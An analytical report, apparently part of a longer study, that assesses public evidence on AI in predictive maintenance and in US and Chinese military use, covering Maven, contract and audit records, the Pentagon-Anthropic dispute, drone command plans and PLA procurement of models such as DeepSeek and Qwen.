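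Xinhua's *AI가 고장 잡고 로봇이 정비 돕고...中 철도 차량 스마트 정비 현장* (2026) describes a depot in Shenyang, China, that services 12,000 railway freight wagons a year. Overhauling a wheelset (an axle with its two wheels) used to take at least 20 workers 150 minutes, and now takes 12 workers 100 minutes. Multiplying workers by minutes suggests a 60% saving in labor, but only if the old and new lines handled the same number of wheelsets at once. Robot arms and driverless carts also do much of the new line's work, so the saving doesn't measure how well AI predicts failures.

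The depot also uses AI to look for faults in photographs of wagons. Staff once had to check more than 30,000 images themselves. Now software screens the images first, and staff recheck only the suspected faults. This probably saves a lot of time, but staff may never review a fault that the software misses, and Xinhua does not report how often that happens.

The evidence for China's railways as a whole, including high-speed lines, is a government plan, which counts as an announcement on the evidence ladder. The government wants at least 20 railway datasets and more than 20 typical uses of AI by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China unveils railway sci-tech innovation plan for 2026-2030* (2026). National Business Daily's *国家铁路局* (2026) reports that the plan also calls for research on AI in maintenance and for models that can make accurate predictions from the railways' operating data.

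Conch, a large cement producer, uses more than 40 AI applications built on a model it developed with Huawei (Xinhua, *China's cement sector goes digital, green amid nationwide AI drive*, 2026). One predicts the strength of clinker, the material ground into cement, before the laboratory results arrive. Another adjusts the kiln to burn less coal. Conch says coal use fell significantly but gives no figure. Both applications improve production rather than equipment maintenance.

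| Deployment | Reported result | Who reported it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trucking | 20% fewer roadside breakdowns | Industry sources | Not stated |
| US railroads | Maintenance costs may fall 8% to 10% | Industry sources | Not stated |
| Shenyang wagon depot | 12 workers for 100 minutes per overhaul | The depot | At least 20 workers for 150 minutes, mostly by hand |
| Conch cement | Over 40 AI applications in use | The company | None |

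The Chinese depot has the clearest baseline of the four, but its result is mainly about robots.

### What auditors found in the US armed forces

The US military spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons. It first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but twenty years later GAO found that the services had not fully implemented it on any weapon system under review. Many aircraft had the sensors, and the Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology, but it did not regularly use the forecasts to replace parts or put off scheduled work on any of its aircraft.

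The US military services still reported some successes. Sensors on one Apache helicopter detected a faulty nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Marine Corps reported that after 18 months, its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of service and needed 69% fewer maintenance hours.

| Equipment | Reported saving | Saving per machine per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million in six years | $1,600 |
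| Eight C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million in under two years | More than $75,000 |
| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million in two years | $250,000 |

The Army saves less per vehicle than the low end of the range that the trucking industry claims. This could be because the Army's system works less well, its vehicles travel fewer miles or the industry exaggerates.

These savings are estimates of what the services would otherwise have spent, so they depend on assumptions about failures that never happened. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawks while freeing 5,324 maintenance hours, or about $40,000 per hour freed. On Chinooks, the savings were under $4,000 per hour freed. Labor can't account for most of the Black Hawk savings, so they must come largely from parts or damage the Army believes it prevented.

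Comparing results before and after a system is introduced can also mislead. Incidents in which Navy pilots had problems such as lack of oxygen rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy introduced a predictive system in 2019 and says incidents then fell by about 80%. The system may have caused much of the drop, but an organization usually acts on a problem when it is unusually bad and might have eased anyway, and it usually tries several remedies at once. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

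GAO made 16 recommendations, and the services had carried out nine by January 2026, the date of GAO's latest follow-up.

| What GAO asked for | Army | Navy | Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| A plan with milestones | Done | Done | Open | Done |
| Measures and goals | Open | Done | Open | Open |
| Regular monitoring of results | Open | Done | Open | Open |

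Most US military services have organized and planned for predictive maintenance, but only the Navy has met GAO's recommendations on measuring whether it works. The Navy's measures include hours of unscheduled maintenance per flight hour, which should fall if the forecasts are useful.

US Air Force officials said in summer 2026 that most of their AI maintenance projects were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). The service already uses forecasting software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. It plans to add AI to B-52 maintenance within a year, though the officer in charge warned that getting reliable results from decades of records is "very difficult to do in practice".

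In October 2026 the US Navy raised a contract with Gecko Robotics from $54 million to as much as $300 million, as Simkins (2026) reported in *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M*. Gecko uses robots, drones and fixed sensors to inspect hulls, decks and welds, and says it can save up to $8 million in repairs per ship. If the Navy spent the full $300 million, it would need to save that maximum on 38 ships to recover its money. The larger contract shows that the Navy wants more of the service, but the savings estimate comes from Gecko.

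A GAO director said in May 2026 that the share of US weapons able to perform their missions had declined (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*). Readiness might have fallen further without predictive maintenance. The military is also short of parts and trained mechanics, and a unit that has neither can do little with a correct forecast.

### What is known about the PLA

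The PLA, China's armed forces, buys similar technology, but the public record consists mostly of purchases. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 343 public AI contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had awarded between April and November 2020. It classed 38 of them, or 11%, as maintenance, repair, logistics or sustainment. One supplier, Sucheon Technologies, specializes in recognizing machine faults by sound.

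The 38 contracts include "smart warehouses" that predict and fill orders for supplies, so fewer than 38 were for predicting failures. CSET put the average AI contract at about $240,000. At that price, all 38 would have cost about $9 million, much less than the original Gecko contract. But CSET thinks the PLA's most expensive AI projects are probably classified, so the total is a poor measure of the PLA's full spending.

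Newer research doesn't update the 11% figure. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, but it concentrates on areas such as command, intelligence and targeting, and does not count requests by task. On 4 December 2026 the PLA held the final of its first contest in algorithms for managing units' equipment, according to PLA Daily's *首届“智管杯”部队装备精细化管理算法应用大赛举办* (2026). The contest shows that the PLA is interested in such software, but not that any unit relies on it.

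GAO's reports can make the United States look worse than China because they document American failures, while the PLA doesn't seem to publish comparable audits. Outsiders see what the PLA wants to buy but rarely learn whether the purchases worked. The PLA may or may not have the same problems with unused sensors and unmeasured results.

### Why nobody can rank the two countries

The available figures don't show whether the US or China is ahead in either civilian or military maintenance. They measure different things, and few include a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system.

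Firms have reason to keep better figures private. An airline that knows which parts fail early can use that knowledge in negotiations with suppliers, and competitors could learn about a factory's costs from its savings. Vendors publish results, but they choose which ones. Suppose a vendor installs a useless system in many factories that each average 20 breakdowns a year. If breakdowns occur independently, about one factory in six will have 15 or fewer the following year by chance. The vendor could truthfully advertise that breakdowns at each of these factories fell to at least 25% below average.

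Counts of AI use can also easily miss maintenance software. The US military services use several names for it, including "condition-based maintenance" and "enhanced reliability-centered maintenance", neither of which mentions AI. A factory manager whose pump came with a vibration monitor may say in a survey that the factory uses no AI. Xinhua's cement report cites a Chinese ministry's figure that more than 30% of the country's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by mid-2026, but this could overstate AI use in maintenance because it doesn't separate maintenance from other uses.

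Freight railroads might offer the fairest comparison, because both countries inspect trains automatically as they pass. Operators would need to publish the faults caught, faults missed and false alarms, along with the cost of breakdowns before and after they installed the inspection systems. The result would still apply only to railroads, because power grids, steelworks and power plants have different machines and much higher costs when one stops.

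## Establishing what the US military does with AI

The US military uses AI routinely, mainly to sort intelligence and plan strikes. By September 2026 its main system, Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users. Public evidence on whether AI makes the military more effective is much weaker. The planned command for autonomous drones is not yet operating.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders have to piece the picture together from records that people made for other purposes.

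| Kind of record | Example | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027 | What the Pentagon wants to pay for | Whether Congress will agree |
| Contract record | Palantir's contract for Maven | Who sells what, and how much the government has committed | Whether anyone uses the product |
| Audit | GAO's 2025 report on linking up command systems | Problems that officials did not advertise | The position today, since audits take a long time |
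| Testimony to Congress | A Palantir executive's 2024 statement about Maven's users | What a witness will say on the record | An independent measurement |
| Company statement | Palantir's figure for Maven's growth | What the company wants buyers to believe | Results the company would rather not publish |
| Court record | The Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic | Facts that each side had to put in writing | Anything neither side needed for its case |
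| Leak | A November 2026 memo on drones | Plans that officials had not announced | Whether the plans were carried out |

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, which the news site The Intercept had to sue to get. Such evidence is usually more convincing than what the Pentagon chooses to release. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, for up to $200 million per company. The contracts prove that the companies took on this work, but many pages are heavily redacted, and a contract for a prototype doesn't show that the prototype worked.

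### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The project led to a software platform called Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform in detail, using official demonstrations, news reports, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

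The military collects far more images than its analysts can look at. CSIS cites Maxar, a commercial satellite company, which said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024.

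Computer-vision models, neural networks trained to recognize objects in images, mark possible targets on the map with yellow boxes. A person checks each label. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the target, based on time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a news story reposted by LexisNexis.

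The US military added language models later. Staff use them to answer questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections, suggest courses of action and help work out which intelligence the US may share with allies.

An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models make it another five times as fast. Even if both numbers are right, they may apply to only part of the work. Suppose the search for a target takes 40 minutes, and approving the strike and getting an aircraft into position take another 20. Making the search ten times as fast would cut the total from 60 minutes to 24. Making it another five times as fast would save only about three more minutes, so the whole process would be about three times as fast even though the search was 50 times as fast.

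Videos of the system can also mislead. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and carries part of the plan forward. CSIS notes that the video illustrated features Palantir was planning. Many such features have since reached users, but the video did not show what soldiers had in 2023.

### What Maven costs

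The $1.3 billion often quoted for the main Maven contract is its ceiling, the most the government may order under it. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, the Pentagon signed the contract in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million and raised it by $795 million a year later. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they were preparing for a large increase in demand over the following four years.

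By September 2025 the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $292.7 million under the contract. This was 23% of the ceiling, so reporting the ceiling as spending would overstate it more than fourfold. HigherGov also gives a figure of $328.9 million, but that seems to include $36.2 million of backlog.

The ceiling looks better as a forecast, because the Pentagon had committed about $220 million a year. At that rate, the total would reach about $1.1 billion when the ordering period ends in May 2029.

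One contract's total can also understate spending on Maven, because military units buy it through other contracts too. In January 2026, for example, the Army Sustainment Command placed an order worth up to $3.2 million under a different contract, according to HigherGov.

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another system for managing battles. That is about ten times the earlier yearly rate for the Maven contract alone, but the figure covers two systems and is only a request, so it does not show that spending on Maven rose tenfold.

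The firmer sign of commitment is a March 2026 memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg. It made Maven a "program of record", with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo as promising "stable funding". Feinberg also put all of Maven under the Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

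### How many people use Maven

| Date | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Tens of thousands" | Palantir's chief technology officer, to Congress |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Reports cited by CSIS |
| About a year later | Roughly 80,000 | CSIS, assuming the number doubled every six months |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | A Pentagon official |

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the newest figure, which fits the trend since May 2025 fairly well. The number of users grew from 20,000 to 100,000 in 16 months, doubling about every seven months, a little slower than the six months Palantir claims.

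The 2024 figure of tens of thousands of users conflicts with Palantir's statement that the number of users had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would mean Maven had between about 3,000 and 11,000 during 2024. The two figures may count different things, such as people with accounts and people who logged in recently. The executive was also urging Congress to provide more money for Maven at the time.

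Suppose a base gives accounts to 1,000 people. In a typical month 400 log in, and 50 use the system every day for their work. A press officer could truthfully report 1,000 users, but the number of daily users is a better measure of how much the base depends on the software.

Wider access tends to increase the first number most. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands and organizations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). This shows that Marines can get the system, but it is weak evidence of how many of them need it.

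There is better evidence that Maven has become part of ordinary work. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The count is rough, but staff who have lost their old tools are likely to use the new one.

### Chatbots for general work

GenAI.mil gives military staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work such as drafting and summarizing. Officials who use it told Vincent about very different experiences (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

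One official won't look at any work that the team hasn't "run through AI at least once", partly to make people learn to use it. An order like that raises usage figures even if the work doesn't improve.

Another official, who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, says that 20 minutes there achieves as much as four hours on government systems, though this is one person's impression. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. But in July the Navy had photographed the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build AI agents. Access may differ between networks or units, so a single count of GenAI.mil users may combine people with quite different tools.

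### Commercial models on classified networks

A classified network is a government computer network that carries secret information and is cut off from the public internet. Staff can't use a model through the company's website, so the supplier and the government have to install it inside the network and connect it to protected systems. This takes much longer than buying a subscription.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put a model on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Its model, Claude, then supplied Maven's language features. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) reached their own agreements to do the same in 2026.

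Although the three companies had signed agreements, it was unclear when CSIS wrote its account which of their models, if any, Maven would offer. By September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael was describing what Maven's users thought of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so people had at least tried both there. He did not describe anyone using Google's Gemini on Maven.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

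Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused. These details come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

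On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon holds that the armed forces must be free to use their software for anything lawful. Michael argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that its objections raised concern that the software might stop working. Anthropic says that it has no "back door" or remote "kill switch". It also says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

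Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far split on the designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

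The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the law covers any risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. It reasoned that the risk remained even without a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law deals with deception because "manipulate" appears in it beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic, Henderson noted, had stated its restrictions openly.

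The second designation therefore still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

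The dispute also shows how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. Michael has called it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, he said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, a long time to go without a planned alternative but much less than it usually takes to replace a weapon.

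Michael says Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok much faster than both. He was defending the decision to switch, and he gave no test results. He may also have been comparing new models with an older version of Claude.

Having several models protects the Pentagon if one developer falls behind or refuses a contract term. It doesn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, which won the main Maven contract without competition and whose platform would be much harder to replace than a model. The court's point about new versions also applies to any closed model, since its developer decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon could avoid this by running an open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo on its own machines, but that model would be weaker than the best closed ones.

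### What is known about use in operations

Public claims about AI in the operations of 2026 rest on sources of very different quality.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A contractor used Claude for a sensitive military operation abroad | The Pentagon, in a memorandum described by the appeals court |
| That operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January | News reports that Anthropic gave the court |
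| The military used Claude through Maven in the war in Iran | News reports cited by CSIS |
| Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours | CSIS |

The first claim has the strongest support, because Michael made it in an official memorandum as a reason for excluding Anthropic. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, and Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The court described the memorandum without naming the operation, so the link to Maduro depends on press reports. The court also did not explain in its opinion what Claude did, which could have been planning a route or summarizing a document.

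Claude is only one part of the Maven platform, and most of Maven's work with images uses computer vision. Evidence that the military used Maven to choose targets in Iran therefore does not show that a chatbot chose them.

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, and planners can prepare a list of fixed targets months before a war. Isolating Maven's contribution would require knowing how many targets it found or processed that staff would otherwise have missed or reached too late.

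The count also leaves out mistakes, and CSIS gives no error rate for Maven. If the error rate stays the same, faster targeting does more accidental harm each day. At a 2% error rate, for example, going from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 would raise the number of mistaken strikes from two to 20.

### Maven on the evidence ladder

| Level | Best public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 | Certain |
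| Bought | $292.7 million committed by September 2025 | Firm, from contract records |
| Installed | In use in every combatant command by March 2026 | Firm |
| In routine use | More than 100,000 users in September 2026, and older systems replaced | Good, though "user" could mean several things |
| Shown to have an effect | A much smaller team matched an older one in exercises | Partial |

Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in each region of the world or for a function such as transport. All of them have Maven, which makes it much more widely deployed than most of the AI systems in mines and factories.

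The exercises provide the best evidence for the top level. In 2023 and 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series called Scarlet Dragon. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the US cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in the military's history.

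That is a hundredfold difference in staff, and unlike most claims about military AI, it includes a baseline. But networks, sensors and weapons also improved independently of Maven in the twenty years between the two cells. An exercise is also easier than a war, because the organizers decide what the targets are and nobody is trying to deceive the analysts or cut their communications. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same exercise, one with Maven and one without, and compare the targets found, the time taken and the mistakes made.

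There is little public proof beyond this point. GAO's April 2025 report found that the Pentagon had not set or tracked concrete goals for its wider effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons, in which Maven now has a central role. GAO had found the same weakness in predictive maintenance. The Pentagon may have better results that it keeps secret, but if it isn't tracking progress toward its goals, it may not know how well these programs work either.

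### Autonomous drones

The words "drone", "unmanned" and "autonomous" mean different things. A soldier can steer a drone by video link without any AI, and a drone can follow satellite coordinates with very little. A drone that recognizes a vehicle and attacks it without further instructions needs much more. A count of unmanned machines can therefore include many that use little modern AI, as with driverless trucks in mines.

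Recent American announcements mostly concern who will be in charge. In a memo reported at the start of July 2026, Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

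That day, the headline *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) made it sound as though the command already existed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) published a leaked memo of 30 November that gives the actual timetable.

| Deadline | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
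| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers, including over purchases |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo. The command might therefore open on time but with less authority than Hegseth wants. Vincent's account of the memo doesn't mention a budget or a number of drones. Opening a headquarters would show only that the command had staff and authority, and claims about the drones themselves would need separate evidence.

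The memo does suggest one way to measure their effect. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment worth more than the drones used to destroy it. Suppose a drone costs $5,000 and its target is a vehicle worth $1 million. If one drone in 20 succeeds, each vehicle destroyed costs $100,000 in drones, a tenth of its value. If one in 400 succeeds, it costs $2 million, twice its value. A video of a single successful strike doesn't show how many other drones failed.

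## Establishing what the Chinese military does with AI

The PLA is trying out AI in almost every kind of military work, and it wants to run Chinese commercial models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its closed networks. Outsiders know this mainly from its procurement requests. They know much less about which systems its units use, and almost nothing about how well those systems work.

The most detailed evidence comes from procurement notices, in which PLA units ask for bids or record who won a contract. Researchers at military institutes and defense companies publish papers and apply for patents. These describe experiments in detail but rarely show whether any unit adopted the result. The military press gives the official position on how officers should use AI. Parades and exercises prove that equipment exists, though the organizers choose what spectators see. Foreign intelligence agencies probably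 know more than these sources reveal, but they publish their conclusions without most of the evidence.

### "Intelligentized" warfare and the human commander

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization brought in modern machinery. Informatization links forces through networks and fills those networks with data. Intelligentization uses AI to analyze the data, so that commanders decide faster and weapons strike more precisely. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA is now working on the second and third stages together.

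The Pentagon believes that a theory called "system destruction warfare" guides Chinese planning. The aim is to paralyze an enemy by hitting the connections that hold its forces together. Against a fleet, for example, the PLA might attack the satellites and data links that its ships use to aim, and leave most of the ships alone. Finding such weak points requires combining a lot of data quickly. Chinese military experts want AI to merge satellite data, cyber intelligence and intercepted messages, and to help commanders plan missions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's adaptation of open source LLM for military and security purposes*.

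This is difficult for an army that answers to the Communist Party. Software that drafts a plan in seconds saves little time if an officer must then wait for approval from above, but letting officers act on the software's advice at once would loosen the Party's control.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, traced the official position on AI in command through more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's top military command. That position is that machines may sort data and draft options, but a human commander decides and bears the responsibility. The number of articles making this point rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Its articles about AI increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and the share making this point rose only from about 5% to 6%.

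Lim found these articles by searching for combinations of keywords, so the counts are approximate. The articles are evidence of the line the leadership has approved, but as Lim points out, they can't be used to tell what officers privately believe.

At the same time, the leadership has been removing experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left only Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector on the commission. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's lack of full trust in the army's commanders. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA hopes decision-support software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

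If that is the plan, the purges could undermine it, because an officer who has never run an operation would find it hard to recognize bad advice from a machine. The link between the purges and the plan is Lim's interpretation. Officially, the two generals are suspected of serious violations of discipline and law.

### How to study procurement notices

Probasco and colleagues at CSET used a list of keywords and one of OpenAI's smaller language models to pick out the PLA requests related to AI. The same model translated each request and extracted details of the project. The researchers read a large subset themselves and compared the translations with the original Chinese.

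The filtering step matters most, because few of the PLA's procurement notices concern AI. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 notices, of which 1,000 concern AI, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 950 correct results and 990 wrong ones. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would reduce the wrong results to 99. A filter that looks very accurate can therefore fill half the sample with irrelevant notices unless people check the results.

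Researchers also have to decide what counts as military AI. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a camera detects, so a request for "target detection" may have nothing to do with weapons. An "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. CSET kept most doubtful cases, but these problems led it not to count the requests by task. Its definition includes hardware that "may" contain AI and excludes medical systems.

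Other researchers have used different filters and reached very different totals. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), covers contracts that the PLA had awarded. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data firm Datenna, is based on a search for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent". For *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems*, the Jamestown Foundation searched for the name of one developer, DeepSeek.

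| Study | What it counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests related to AI | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 |
| McFaul and colleagues | Contract awards related to AI | 2023–2024 | 2,857 |
| Datenna | Tenders containing either of two words | 2020 to 2025 | 1,617 |
| Jamestown Foundation | Notices asking for tools built on DeepSeek | Six months of 2025 | Dozens |

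Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give the share of requests that led to a contract, because a unit may publish three requests for one project: a notice that it intends to buy something, a request for prices and an invitation to bid. It may also award a contract without publishing the result.

Even the total number of notices is unclear. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would take 34 days to produce the 850,000 records that Datenna collected over more than five years. The two organizations must be counting different things.

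All these studies miss secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. CSET found no requests for major weapons. It thinks the PLA publishes notices partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so the sample probably contains too many cheap experiments and commercial products.

A request also doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product, and even a signed contract can go wrong. The PLA bans suppliers that break its procurement rules. SecurityWeek reports on a review of such bans on Chinese cybersecurity companies with military ties, which found that six came from the PLA's new Cyberspace Force.

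The requests in CSET's study are also no longer online. Because the documents are sensitive, CSET does not cite them individually, so readers have to ask the researchers about sources. CSET's data is missing most of the contract awards from the first four months of 2023. In October 2025, Reuters could not verify all of the notices behind the Jamestown Foundation's research.

### What the PLA asks for, and who supplies it

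Many of the requests were for software that gathers information and helps officers decide what to do. One unit wanted a system to follow world events and predict their direction. Others asked for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, or to translate Ukrainian documents. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

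The PLA also seems to be looking for ways around American strengths. CSET found many requests for technology to detect ships and submarines, including AI that would pick out a submarine from faint sonar signals. Other requests were for technology to track satellites. One unit asked for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages to make deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) for psychological warfare. The PLA also wanted software to detect deepfakes.

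Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA is testing prototypes and expects some to fail. Such short deadlines also make it unlikely that the resulting systems were large or thoroughly tested.

In McFaul and colleagues' study of the suppliers, the 2,090 contracts with a published value were worth a total of $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If the 767 contracts without a published value were similar in size, the total would be about $730 million over two years. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so the public AI contracts are on the order of a thousandth of that spending. The contracts are better evidence of what the PLA is interested in than of how much it spends on AI.

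State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of those groups. Roughly 250 of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts were such companies, so they averaged about three each. The PLA therefore gets AI from many small commercial firms while still giving the most work to its traditional suppliers. Some of the firms probably have state ties that they don't report.

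The number of awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study reports 16%. Their total value rose by 12.5%, so the average contract became slightly smaller.

### DeepSeek and Qwen on closed networks

Procurement notices published since 2024 specify Chinese commercial language models by name. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that draws on some of these notices. The report is mainly an investigation of American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, and received classified briefings.

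The table lists the military requests, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model on a military office network, which staff could adapt to local needs | GLM, from Z.ai (Zhipu) |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen |
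| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents, on an internal network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where staff practice on simulated computer networks | DeepSeek |

The May document was only a request for comments, an earlier stage than an invitation to bid.

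Open weights make this kind of purchase easy, and the hardware can be modest. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits in the memory of two Nvidia H100 chips. The PLA doesn't need the developer's permission or help, so a notice that names DeepSeek's model isn't evidence that the company worked with the military.

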